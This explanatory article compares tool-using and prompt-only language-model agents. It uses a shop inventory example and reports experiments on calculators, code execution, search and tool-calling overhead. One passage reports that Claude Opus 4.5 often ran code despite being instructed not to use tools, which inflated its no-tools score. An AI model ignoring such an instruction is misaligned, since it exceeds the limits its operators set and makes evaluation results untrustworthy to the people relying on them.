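# Tool-Using and Prompt-Only Language-Model Agents: Reliability, Reliance on Memory, and Risk in Sequential Decisions

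## What the two kinds of agent are and how they can be compared

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose a series of actions. The model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Businesses use such agents to write software, answer customers, order stock and trade shares. A *prompt-only agent* bases its decisions on the text it is given and what the model learned in training. A *tool-using agent* can also call outside programs, such as a search engine, a database or an ordering system, and it chooses which to call and when during the task. Both kinds can run on the same model. A designer choosing between them wants to know which makes fewer mistakes over a long run of decisions, and which does more damage when it makes one.

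### The model, its context and the loop

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building a reply one token at a time. The numbers that determine the function's output are its *weights*. Training sets them, at first by making the model better at predicting text collected from the web, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Whatever the model can state without looking it up, such as the capital of Peru or the rough price of a share in 2023, comes from the weights. This is *recalled knowledge*, which much of the literature calls parametric memory.

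Everything else must come from the *context*, which is all the text the model can read at one step: instructions, history and any tool results. If yesterday's sales are in neither the weights nor the context, the model can only guess them.

The *harness* is the software around the model that builds the prompt and carries out the actions the model chooses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

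A prompt-only agent runs in a simpler loop. The model writes its decision as text, such as an order for 25 units, and the harness extracts the number, places the order and puts the new situation into the next prompt. The agent can therefore still affect the world, but it cannot request anything before it decides.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a shop's agent has a tool named "get_stock". Before the task starts, the harness places a definition of the tool in the context: its name, a sentence on what it does and the arguments it takes, here an item's name. The model never receives the tool's code. To use the tool, the model writes a short structured record (tool: get_stock; item: umbrella) instead of ordinary prose, then stops. The harness looks up umbrellas in the shop's database, finds 55 and adds that figure to the context as text, with a label linking it to the request. It then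 sends the model the full context again, including the original instructions, the request and the result. The model continues from there and may call another tool or give its answer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers, rather than the customer's, run the code, but the steps happen in the same order.

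The result reaches the model as text, like everything else in the context. The model can misread it or ignore it, and a wrong figure from the database looks like a correct one. Each call also lengthens the context. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn and use up its context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once.

### Decisions that depend on one another

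The comparison matters most where each decision affects the next. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe such tasks with a standard piece of mathematics, the partially observable Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- The *state* sₜ is everything about the world at step t that bears on what happens next. For the shop, that includes the units on the shelf, the orders on their way and the customers' real appetite for umbrellas.
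- The *observation* oₜ is the part of the state that the agent gets to see.
- The *action* aₜ is what the agent does. The next state follows with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), so it depends on chance and on the action together.
- The *reward* R(sₜ, aₜ) is a score for the step, such as the day's profit. The agent's goal is a high expected total.
- The *horizon* T is the number of dependent steps.

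In a sequential decision task, earlier choices change the situation in which later ones are made. For example, a shop that orders too many umbrellas on Monday still has the extra stock on Tuesday. A hundred-question quiz isn't sequential in this sense, because a wrong answer to one question doesn't change the next.

The agent chooses each action with a probability that depends on the history. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes this probability as π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) lists the observations and actions up to the latest observation. Recalled knowledge does not appear in cₜ because it is stored in the model's weights, which define π. The model can also write out its reasoning before it acts, known as *chain of thought*, which lengthens the context but adds no outside observation.

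A tool call returns a result, so the agent chooses its next action from π(a | cₜ, call, result), using evidence it lacked before the call. Some calls only retrieve information, while others, such as placing an order, change the state of the world. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) splits the probability of a call into P(tool | history) × P(arguments | history, tool). An agent may therefore pick the wrong tool, or pick the right one and ask it about the wrong item.

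Many harnesses also keep *stored notes*, text saved outside the model and put back into the context in later steps or tasks. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds these notes to the formula as a separate input, alongside the observation and the task description. Either kind of agent can have stored notes.

### The range of designs

Several common arrangements fall between an agent that has only its memory and one that can freely choose its tools. The table describes them for the shop.

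| Design | What the model has when it decides | What selects the data and the calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled knowledge only | The name of the item and the rules of the task | Nothing; the model relies on its weights |
| Prepared table | Recent sales, deliveries and prices, as text | The harness, in the same way every day |
| Computed recommendation | The table and a suggested order | The harness, with a formula |
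| Fixed pipeline | The output of earlier stages | The designers, before the task begins |
| Free choice of tools | Whatever results it has asked for so far | The model, during the task |

A prompt-only agent may work from recalled knowledge alone, from a prepared table, or from a computed recommendation, which gives it a worked-out answer to start from. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that receives a recommendation. Each period, the harness gives the model the stock figures, the demand history and an order computed with a standard formula, which the model may follow or override. They also built the reverse, in which the model estimates demand and the formula sets the order. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran trading agents with stock identifiers only, with a prepared table, or with six tools to call freely.

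A *fixed-pipeline agent* may use the same databases and calculators as a tool-using agent, but its code determines when they are used. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction between "workflows", in which code sets the path in advance, and "agents", in which the model directs its own process. Writers on trading systems call the first kind procedural and the second adaptive.

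Agents have only recently been allowed to choose their tools freely. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues prompted a large Google model with a few worked examples that mixed written thoughts with actions, such as Wikipedia searches. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues instead trained a model to choose. They had it insert calls to a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained it on the resulting text. Toolformer could make at most one call per input, so today's agents, which call tools in a loop, owe more to ReAct.

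A system's published name is a poor guide to where it falls in this range, so it is safer to look at what the model could see and do. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs*, Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) programmed ReAct and a second agent whose published description looked very different, and found that their code differed only marginally.

### A worked example: the shop's stock

The shop opens with 100 umbrellas. It sells 30 on the first day and 45 on the second. On the third day, it receives 50 in the morning and sells 20. Tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus arrivals minus sales, or Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + Aₜ − sₜ in the notation of Baek and colleagues (sₜ here means sales, not the state). The shop therefore ends the third day with 100 − 30 − 45 + 50 − 20 = 55 umbrellas. Its policy is to top up to 80 each evening, so the right order is 25.

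A prompt-only agent that has only the history must calculate the 55 by finding every relevant line, using each one once, and distinguishing deliveries that have arrived from orders still on their way. If it misses the delivery, it gets 5, orders 75 and ends up with 130 umbrellas. If it counts the 50 twice, once at ordering and once at arrival, it gets 105 and orders nothing. Any current model can handle five numbers, but the task gets harder with scale. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a vending business for 180 days across 20 sites with shared stock and delivery delays, and an early mistake can remain in the history and affect every later calculation.

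A tool-using agent calls get_stock and reads 55, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the stock level from the history. But it can fail in other ways. It may rely on a figure from two days ago instead of calling the tool. It may query the wrong item, or mistake the "on order" field for the "on hand" one. If the last day's sales have not reached the database, the tool returns 75, which is also what a prompt-only agent would get by overlooking the last sale. If a clerk entered the delivery twice, the tool returns 105. An agent could notice that 105 is impossible if it also has the history in its context, but not if it sees only the record.

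Many real comparisons fall between the two cases. In the experiments of Baek and colleagues, the harness gives even the agent without the formula its current stock and the orders in transit, so the agent never has to reconstruct the 55. Baek and colleagues still report that models can struggle to track orders in transit, some of which never arrive, leaving the agent to infer the loss.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

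A tool can supply new information, exact calculation, a reliable record or the power to act. For the shop, these might come from a weather forecast, a calculator, the stock database and the ordering system. If an agent with all four tools earns more than a prompt-only agent, the whole gain might come from the forecast. In that case, the owner could have put the forecast in the prompt and done without tools. Comparing an agent that has every tool with one that has none doesn't show which tool produced the gain, or whether a tool was needed at all.

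The four do not rise and fall together. *TIDE-Bench* (2026), which measures the gain from turning tools on, found its largest average gain on a test of factual lookup and weak or negative gains on mathematics. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) found that a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, gained consistently from tools. The stronger GPT-5 mini gained about one percentage point on average with one toolbox and the ReAct method, and tools mattered most on tasks that required outside actions. The average gain across such tasks depends mostly on which tasks the experimenters chose.

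Field trials are even harder to interpret. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a real vending business, and its results improved after changes to the set-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* lists customer records, inventory lists with purchase prices, a web browser and set procedures among those changes. But new machines opened in other cities over the same period, and Anthropic notes that the phases of the trial had no clean boundary, so nobody can attribute the improvement to any one tool.

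A fair test changes one thing at a time. In the shop example, an experimenter could begin with an agent that has the full history in its prompt. Adding a calculator tests the effect of help with calculation, because the history already holds every number. Printing "stock: 55" in the prompt instead tests the effect of an explicit stock record, and replacing that figure with a lookup that returns the same 55 tests the effect of having to request it. A supplier's warning of a late delivery is new information, which the prompt-only agent can receive as text. To test the power to act, one agent places orders while the other submits the same orders for approval. The experimenter keeps the model version, instructions, execution rules, scoring, and limits on steps and tokens the same in every comparison. Because tool calls use up tokens, a study should state whether it gave the agents equal budgets,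 which test what each design can do with the same resources, or unequal ones, which test which design does better when resource use doesn't matter.

Several studies come close to this standard on single questions. *PRIOR* (2026) ran each saved version of a model on the same 6,431 questions with and without tools. Both conditions included questions that the model answered directly, so the difference measures the value of having tools available. A small difference could mean that the tools were useless or that the model seldom called them. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) separates these explanations by using three conditions: no tool, a forced call every time, and the model's own choice. Comparing the first two shows how much the tool helps, and adding the third shows how well the model judges when to call it.

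*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measures how each part of tool calling affects accuracy. It starts with plain chain of thought, then imposes the tool-calling format without any tools, then allows calls that return nothing useful, and finally provides working tools. The three changes in accuracy add up exactly to the overall gap, so each step has its own figure. The figure for calls that return nothing useful combines two effects, because an agent that gets an empty reply from a calculator suffers from the missing answer as well as from the calling procedure. The design counts both as overhead.

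Even a result from a well-controlled comparison may hold only for the model tested. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) tested two programming agents, each limited to a single tool that runs code. On a benchmark of software repairs, the cost of OpenAI's Codex fell by 19.9 per cent, while that of Anthropic's Claude rose by 14.4 per cent, though the rise was not statistically significant. The choice of model also complicates the main comparison in *SabreAgent* (2026), which concerns stock ordering. Its system uses one model to design an ordering policy in advance, while the published baselines use other models to decide in every period, so the comparison changes both the model and its role. A further test, in which the same model adjusts the finished policy each period, helps to separate the two effects.

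Once two agents in a sequential task have placed different orders, they no longer face the same situation, so comparing their later decisions one by one means little. The experimenter has to compare whole runs and give both agents the same customer demand and delivery delays. Baek and colleagues do this by fixing all demand and delivery times in advance, in 1,320 separate instances. They also run the ordering formula alone, with no language model, as a baseline. Such a baseline is easy to leave out but can be hard to beat. In *AutoVend*, four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based ordering policy.

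## Handing calculation to a tool

An agent that has the shop's full sales history can work out the stock level in two ways. It can do the sum in words: 100 minus 30 is 70, minus 45 is 25, plus 50 is 75, minus 20 is 55. Or it can write the expression 100 − 30 − 45 + 50 − 20 and have a computer evaluate it.

In the first method, each intermediate result is only a likely continuation of the text. No separate mechanism checks that 70 minus 45 is 25 before the next step uses the result. If the model writes 35 instead, it gets 85 and then 65, even though it does both later steps correctly, and orders 15 umbrellas instead of 25. A longer calculation has more places for such a mistake, which is one source of the compounding error in long runs of decisions.

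In the second method, a program called an interpreter, instead of the model, works out the 70, the 25 and the 75 and returns 55. The model still has to copy five numbers and four signs correctly. If it writes a program that reads the sales from a file, it doesn't have to copy the numbers either, and the same short program works for three days of sales or three thousand.

The model still chooses the calculation. If it leaves out the delivery, the interpreter will correctly evaluate 100 − 30 − 45 − 20 and return 5, but the calculation itself will be wrong.

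### An experiment on long calculations

In *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a task from logic circuits. The prompt contains all the information needed to solve it, and only the amount of calculation grows. The circuits are randomly generated, so a model can't have memorised the answers in training.

Each circuit is a list of terms. A term has one switch and three positions chosen from a row of twelve bits (zeros and ones). It equals 1 if its switch is on and all three positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, an operation known as XOR. The model receives the first g terms, where g is the *depth*, along with 32 example rows and the circuit's output for each. It must find the three positions of the next term. There are 220 ways to choose three positions from twelve, so a guess succeeds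 about 0.45 per cent of the time.

The method is the same at every depth:

1. For each row, work out the value of every known term whose switch is on.
2. Remove those values from the row's output. What remains is the value of the unknown term in that row.
3. Take the rows where the unknown term is 1 and find the positions that hold a 1 in all of them. With enough rows, only the three right positions are left.

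For example, if a row's output is 1 and exactly one known term is 1 in that row, that term accounts for the output, so the unknown term must be 0.

On average, half the known switches are on in any row, so the model has to work out about 16 term values across the 32 rows at depth 1, 240 at depth 15 and 496 at depth 31. If it wrongly concludes that the unknown term is 1 in any row, step 3 will always discard at least one of the right positions. Leaving out a single known term gives the wrong result in about nine of the 32 rows.

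Koplow and colleagues designed the examples so that shortcuts fail. The experimenters draw each term independently, so the known terms alone give no hint of the next one. The example rows alone are nearly as useless. For a solver that doesn't know the earlier terms, the probability that a row's output matches the value of the unknown term differs from one half by only

½ |1 − 2ρ|ᵐ

where m is the number of known terms switched on in that row and ρ is the chance that a term's three positions all hold a 1. The experimenters set ρ as close to one half as they could, which with twelve positions is about 0.55. The difference is then 4.5 percentage points when one known term is on and 0.4 points when two are, and it soon becomes negligible.

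They first tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family without tools, on 3,000 circuits spread evenly over depths 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. The models come in two sizes, about 4 billion and about 30 billion weights, and each size has an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Thinking" version, which first writes a long chain of thought. The smaller Instruct model did no better than chance even at depth 1. The larger Thinking model was clearly more accurate than its Instruct counterpart at shallow depths, but its accuracy fell sharply around depth 15, and at depth 31 all four models did no better than chance.

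When the models could write and run code, their error rate no longer depended on depth. Koplow and colleagues show this by calculating how many of the known terms a perfect calculator would need to see to score as well as the model did. With code execution, that number rose by 0.96 to 1.08 for each term added to the circuit, so the models behaved as if they used essentially all the terms. Without execution, it rose by 0.71 to 1.04. The 1.04 belongs to the smaller Thinking model and is misleading, because partial work can give the right answer at shallow depths and the model's accuracy collapsed from depth 15 on.

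An agent with tools also builds up a record of its earlier programs and their results, which might itself help. In a later version of the paper, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow and colleagues test this. The models kept the history of their tool use at depth 31 but had to find the next term without running any more code. Their accuracy was between 0 and 0.4 per cent, no better than guessing, so they needed to run code again for each new term. Models without tools were already guessing at this depth, so the test could detect a benefit from the history but not a harm.

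At depth 31, averaged over 500 runs, tools increased total token use by at most about 35 per cent. This largest increase occurred in 4-billion-weight models that needed several calls. The 30-billion-weight models often used fewer tokens with tools than without, because a short program replaced a long calculation in words. Running the code took less than a second, so most of the waiting time was spent generating the model's text. In tasks with less calculation to save, the format and procedure of tool calling can lower accuracy, a loss known as the tool-use tax.

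Stronger models show the same pattern at greater depths. In early 2026, Koplow and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 60 prompts each, at depths 31, 63 and 127. Half the prompts told the model not to use tools. Models that used tools were right almost every time, even at depth 127, which requires about 2,000 term values. Without tools, accuracy dropped substantially as depth grew, though at depth 31 these models still did far better than the small ones. Each combination of model, depth and condition had only about ten prompts, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The ban on tools was also only an instruction, and Opus often ran code anyway. This inflated its "no tools" score, and the experimenters couldn't reliably tell which answers were affected.

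These results are strong evidence about one kind of work, in which the method is known, the data are complete and the only difficulty is the number of operations. They are consistent with the weak gains on mathematics that *TIDE-Bench* found, since a current model can do a short calculation without a tool, so adding one helps little. The experiment also tests each step separately, and the model always starts from a correct list of terms, whereas a shop's agent has to build on its own earlier work.

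### How much a model must memorise

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, offer a theoretical reason why tools help, at least for small models. They first asked Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights to check stated answers to sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. Half the answers were right, and the rest were off by at most 5 per cent. The larger model's accuracy stayed stable as the sums grew longer, while the smaller model's dropped significantly. Most of that drop disappeared when the smaller model wrote a line of code to do the check.

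Their theorem concerns an even simpler question, whether a + b = c. The numbers a and b run from 0 to M − 1, and c runs from 0 to 2M − 2, so there are roughly 2M³ possible questions. For numbers below 1,000, that is about two billion. A learning algorithm sees a set X of solved examples, about as many as there are possible questions, and produces a model with weights θ. Kang and colleagues measure memorisation by the *mutual information* I(X; θ | P), which is the amount the weights reveal about the particular examples in X beyond what follows from the task itself, P. They state two results for any learning algorithm whose error rate is very close to the best possible:

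- Without a tool, I(X; θ | P) = Ω(M³). The memorised information grows at least in proportion to M³.
- With a tool that performs the check, I(X; θ | P) = 0.

The first result relies on a theorem, proved by Gavin Brown and colleagues in 2021, that for some tasks an accurate learner must store information in proportion to the size of its training set. The second result holds because the tool gives the right verdict on every question, whatever examples the model was trained on. The weights therefore don't need to depend on X, and if they don't, they contain no information about it.

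The zero depends on the theorem's generous assumptions that the tool is correct and that the model always calls it, passes it the right three numbers and reports its verdict faithfully. A real model has to learn those last three steps, so "zero" covers only facts about sums, not the skill of using the tool.

A more basic objection to the M³ bound is that it treats every sum as a separate fact. A child who can add single digits and carry the one can check sums of any length, and a model that has learned the same procedure doesn't need a table of two billion entries. The argument that gives zero for the tool would also give zero for a learner with this procedure built in, since its weights wouldn't depend on the examples either. The bound therefore applies to a learner that has only the examples and finds no rule in them. The 3-billion-weight model's steady accuracy on longer sums suggests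 that some quite small models do better than such a learner. Kang and colleagues call the setting simplified and idealised, and offer the theorem as a conceptual illustration.

The theorem doesn't extend to open-ended decisions, because it requires a tool that can determine the correct answer. A calculator can confirm that 100 − 30 − 45 + 50 − 20 = 55. But whether the shop should order 25 umbrellas depends on next week's weather, customer demand and the cost of unsold stock, so no program can determine whether that order is right when it is placed. A formula can recommend an order from a forecast, as later comparisons of inventory agents show, but the forecast may be wrong. Even in these decisions, the model can use a tool for the arithmetic instead of relying on its weights.

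Kang and colleagues use this idea as a filter. A small model writes 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, and for each one it writes a program to check the calculations. The software discards the solutions that fail, and a language model then checks and scores the rest. They trained the small model for both kinds of checking on examples from larger models. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, a 1-billion-weight Llama model with this filter scored higher than an 8-billion-weight one, but the comparison is uneven because the larger model gave only one answer to each problem. In a fairer test, which held the 64 solutions fixed and changed only the checking, the 1-billion-weight checker with the code filter beat an 8-billion-weight checker without it. The code added an average of 611 tokens per solution, or about 12 per cent, to the 5,006 already used for writing and checking.

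A second theorem in *T1* describes when such a filter helps. Suppose that half of a model's solutions are right, that the checker accepts a right solution with probability q, and that it rejects a wrong one with probability p. The software picks at random among the accepted solutions, or among all of them if the checker accepts none. With N solutions, the chance that the final pick is right is

(1 − xᴺ) · q/(q + 1 − p) + xᴺ · (1 − q)/(1 − q + p), where x = (1 + p − q)/2.

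This chance rises with p. With four solutions and q = 0.8, for instance, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 increases it from about 71 to 82 per cent. But the result holds q fixed, which assumes that a stricter filter rejects no more correct solutions than a looser one. In practice a stricter filter may well reject more of them, and it cannot recover them afterwards.

### A frontier model with and without tools

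AI companies often publish a model's scores on the same test with and without tools, but the difference may not measure the value of calculation alone. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, includes such a pair of scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of that evaluation, the model scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them, a gain of 7.9 points, or about 200 questions.

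The tools let the model calculate by running code, search the web, and open the pages it found. It could also work for longer, because the harness compressed its context every 50,000 tokens and let it continue up to 3 million. Any of these abilities could account for the 200 questions. Search can turn up the answers, since people discuss the test's questions online. Anthropic blocked known sources of these discussions, had another Claude model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the review confirmed that the tested model had looked it up.

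The gap between scores with and without tools was smaller for the next model, Claude Mythos 5. A reader in a Hacker News discussion of its *System Card*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, listed the scores as 59.0 per cent without tools and 64.5 per cent with them. The score without tools had risen by 2.2 points since April, while the score with tools had hardly changed. To isolate the effect of calculation, Anthropic would have to report a third score, with code execution on and web access off.

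### Where calculation tools fail

An agent can reach a wrong answer even when its calculation tool computes correctly, for example because the formula is wrong. In the circuit experiment, the smaller Thinking model's first program was often not good enough at large depths, and the model's accuracy improved as Koplow and colleagues allowed it more rounds of running and revising its code. Revision works best when the mistake produces a visible error, such as a crash or a list of four positions where there should be three. A program that omits the shop's delivery runs without an error and returns a believable 5. In *T1*, the filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting, where it is fairly clear what to compute. Results got worse in geometry and on the hardest problems, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the checking programs are less effective there.

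A program with the right formula can still give a wrong result if its input is wrong. Unless the program can read the data directly, the model has to copy them from its context into the code, and Koplow and colleagues name this copying as a remaining weakness of tool use. At depth 31, the model has to copy 32 rows of zeros and ones along with the full list of known terms. In the shop example, copying a single sale of 45 as 54 makes the stock 46 and the order 34, and the interpreter cannot detect the error. Letting the program read the sales database removes the copying error, but any mistake in the database still affects the result.

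Finally, the model may misread a correct result. If a program prints the stock, 55, and the order, 25, on one line without labels, the model may order 55 umbrellas. Designers can prevent some of these mistakes by taking the model out of the last step. For mathematics problems, the software in *T1* takes the verdict directly from the program's output, so the model cannot misread it. But when the tool retrieves Wikipedia passages to check a factual claim, the model has to read them and judge whether they support the claim, so it can again make mistakes.

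## What calling a tool costs

Calling a tool can leave an agent worse off even when the tool returns the right number, because the model may make mistakes when writing the request or using the result. In long calculations, the gain from running code far outweighs the harm from these mistakes, but in short ones there may be little gain.

### Taking the loss apart

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang and colleagues measured the tax on two sets of questions. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total, 72.

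Real requests often contain irrelevant material, so the experimenters made four altered versions of each question. GPT-4o mini wrote the extra sentences, which were of four kinds:

- background, such as "Clips are commonly sold in bulk during seasonal events"
- similar events involving someone else, such as Marcus selling clips last summer
- vague rumours, such as a report that Natalia sold clips to some friends
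- paraphrases of facts already in the question

The extra sentences could not introduce new numbers, so they gave the model no wrong figures to calculate with. The 500 GSM8K problems yielded 2,500 questions, including the originals.

Three models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 mini) answered every question under the study's four main conditions: chain of thought (CoT), the tool-calling format without tools (Format), calls that return nothing useful (Empty) and working tools (Full). The steps between them split the total gap into three parts:

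Acc(Full) − Acc(CoT) = computation gain + calling overhead + format cost

The computation gain is Acc(Full) − Acc(Empty), the calling overhead is Acc(Empty) − Acc(Format), and the format cost is Acc(Format) − Acc(CoT). A negative calling overhead or format cost means a loss of accuracy.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 85.44 per cent with chain of thought, 84.84 with the format only, 30.64 with empty calls and 52.08 with a working calculator. The gap between the working calculator and chain of thought is therefore 21.44 − 54.20 − 0.60 = −33.36 points. The model solved 2,136 of the 2,500 questions without a calculator and 1,302 with one. The table gives the parts of the gap for all three models, in percentage points.

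| Task and model | Computation gain | Calling overhead | Format cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | +21.44 | −54.20 | −0.60 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | +24.84 | −27.64 | −12.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1 mini | +27.76 | −37.92 | −3.96 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | +15.63 | −14.23 | −3.87 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | +0.96 | −1.91 | −0.17 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 mini | +1.57 | −0.78 | −1.40 | −0.62 |

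On HotpotQA, the total loss was only 0.62 to 2.47 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one bad step ruins a whole calculation, but a model that searches badly can often still answer from partial evidence or memory.

The overhead figure also includes the harm from the calculator's missing answers. That harm may be large here, because the tool-use instructions tell the model not to do calculations itself. Much of the 54.20-point loss may therefore come from removing the calculator's answers, and much of the 21.44-point gain from restoring them.

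The total of −33.36 avoids this problem, but the two prompts also differ in the written reasoning they require. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, the model must write out its calculation before the answer, while under the tool prompt it only has to give a brief explanation afterward. Some of the loss may therefore come from the prompt writer's choice to require less written reasoning.

The errors fit this reading. When the agents used tools, 58.4 per cent of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers and 69.8 per cent of Qwen3-32B's involved too few successful calculator steps to finish the problem. For example, an agent might divide 48 by 2 and report 24 clips when the problem requires another step.

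In a further test, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever expression the model sent. This raised Qwen3-4B to 89.20 per cent, but GPT-4.1 mini reached only 82.24 per cent, below the 90.72 per cent it scored with chain of thought. This may be because a model that sends 48 ÷ 2 and gets back 72 keeps calculating from there instead of giving 72 as its answer.

### What the calculator added, and how much a gate recovers

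Zhang and colleagues examined the GSM8K questions that each agent answered correctly with a working calculator but incorrectly with empty calls. The *capability overlap* is the share of these questions that chain of thought also solved. It was 89.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B (603 of 673), 94.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 95.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. By this measure, the calculator provided something the model lacked on only 70 of 2,500 questions for Qwen3-4B, 40 for Qwen3-32B and 36 for GPT-4.1 mini.

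Meanwhile, the calling procedure caused the models to get many questions wrong that they could otherwise answer. Of the questions Qwen3-4B got wrong with the calculator, it had solved 79.4 per cent with chain of thought. On HotpotQA the figure was 22.7 per cent, so most of its errors there were on questions it also got wrong with chain of thought. High overlap alone doesn't produce a large loss, since Qwen3-4B's overlap on HotpotQA was 88.0 per cent, almost the same as on GSM8K, but calling caused a much smaller loss there.

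If a model can solve most of the questions it gets wrong, it should get some of them right on a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues built G-STEP to test this. It is a small neural network that runs when the agent is about to give its final answer, and it uses 120 numbers describing the run so far to estimate the probability that more tool use would help. If that probability is at least 5 per cent, the harness prompts the model to recheck its evidence and, if anything is wrong or missing, to call the calculator again with a corrected expression. The researchers trained G-STEP on half the problems and tested it on the rest.

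On the test half, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's GSM8K accuracy from 50.64 to 69.12 per cent. Accuracy rose to 74.88 per cent, recovering about three quarters of the gap to chain of thought, with a variant that also made the model reason in words before calculating again. The better version of the gate recovered 23 per cent of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. On HotpotQA, the gate helped a little or not at all. No model scored higher with the gate than with chain of thought on either task, so for these arithmetic problems a designer would do better to remove the calculator.

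### How general the loss is

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the loss does not depend on distracting text, though they present it as a weakness in handling such text. On the original GSM8K questions, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0 per cent with chain of thought and 51.2 per cent with the calculator, a larger gap than on the questions with distracting sentences added. The other two models also had larger gaps on the original questions. The added sentences lowered Qwen3-4B's chain-of-thought score by about 7 points on average and barely changed its score with the calculator.

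The arithmetic was also easy, the only tool on GSM8K was a calculator, and all three models are weak by the standards of late 2026. If the numbers were too large to multiply by writing out the steps, the overlap would shrink and the calculator would be worth calling.

*TIDE-Bench* also tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, allowing the model to run code, and found a loss of 2.8 points instead of more than 30. The questions differ somewhat, since TIDE-Bench kept the 500 on which Qwen3-4B did worst in a first screening without tools. But a difference this large suggests that the loss depends heavily on the prompt and the harness.

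The benchmark evaluated eight systems with and without tools on six established tests of 500 questions each. The models could execute code on the mathematics tests and relied almost entirely on search on the factual ones. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when tools were turned on.

| Test | What it asks for | Average of eight systems | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
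| SimpleQA | One obscure fact | +25.9 | +35.2 | −5.8 |
| HotpotQA | Several facts combined | +4.1 | +10.2 | −9.2 |
| SQuAD v2 | An answer, or a statement that there is none | −7.4 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | −3.3 | −2.8 | +0.6 |
| MATH | Competition problems | −2.4 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad problems | −0.6 | +5.0 | −8.4 |

Search helped less on HotpotQA than on SimpleQA because HotpotQA also requires the model to combine what it finds. On SQuAD v2, extra passages can lead a model to answer questions that have no answer. The average loss on that benchmark is somewhat misleading because one system, trained specially for search, fell by 32.6 points, more than half of the total loss.

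GPT-5.4 did worse with tools on both SimpleQA and HotpotQA. It could answer many of these questions unaided, so search had fewer wrong answers to correct but could still make correct ones wrong.

### Stronger models

Other tests of 2026 models mostly compare scores with and without tools, which shows the net effect but not the separate gains and losses. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs. It scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time and 0.85 when it could choose. Picking the better of the no-search and forced-search answers to each question would have given 0.94, with a search for only 39 per cent of the questions. Searching therefore improved some answers and made others worse, and the two effects nearly cancelled. The 0.94 is too high a target because GPT-5.5's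 answers vary from run to run, so the better of two attempts would score higher on average than a single attempt even if searching made no difference.

The results are very different when the model cannot do the work itself. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested agents on questions that call for a program that simulates water chemistry. Access to the simulator raised the scores of five models from Anthropic and OpenAI by 15.0 to 41.5 percentage points, but a sixth model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, fell from 40.5 to 23.5 per cent. It used up its allowed steps navigating the simulator's output and often gave no answer. When the harness gave it the raw output instead, it scored 47.0 per cent. The simulator was the same, so the loss came from the way the harness presented the results.

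The format of the call matters for recent models too. A model can request a tool with a structured record, as in the shop example, or with a line of code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared the two on 309 tasks. Writing calls as code raised the accuracy of two GPT-5.6 models by 10.6 points each but lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini by 19.7 to 26.9 points. In a separate test with chains of 2 to 20 calls, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8 to 96.2 per cent, though on only 52 tasks.

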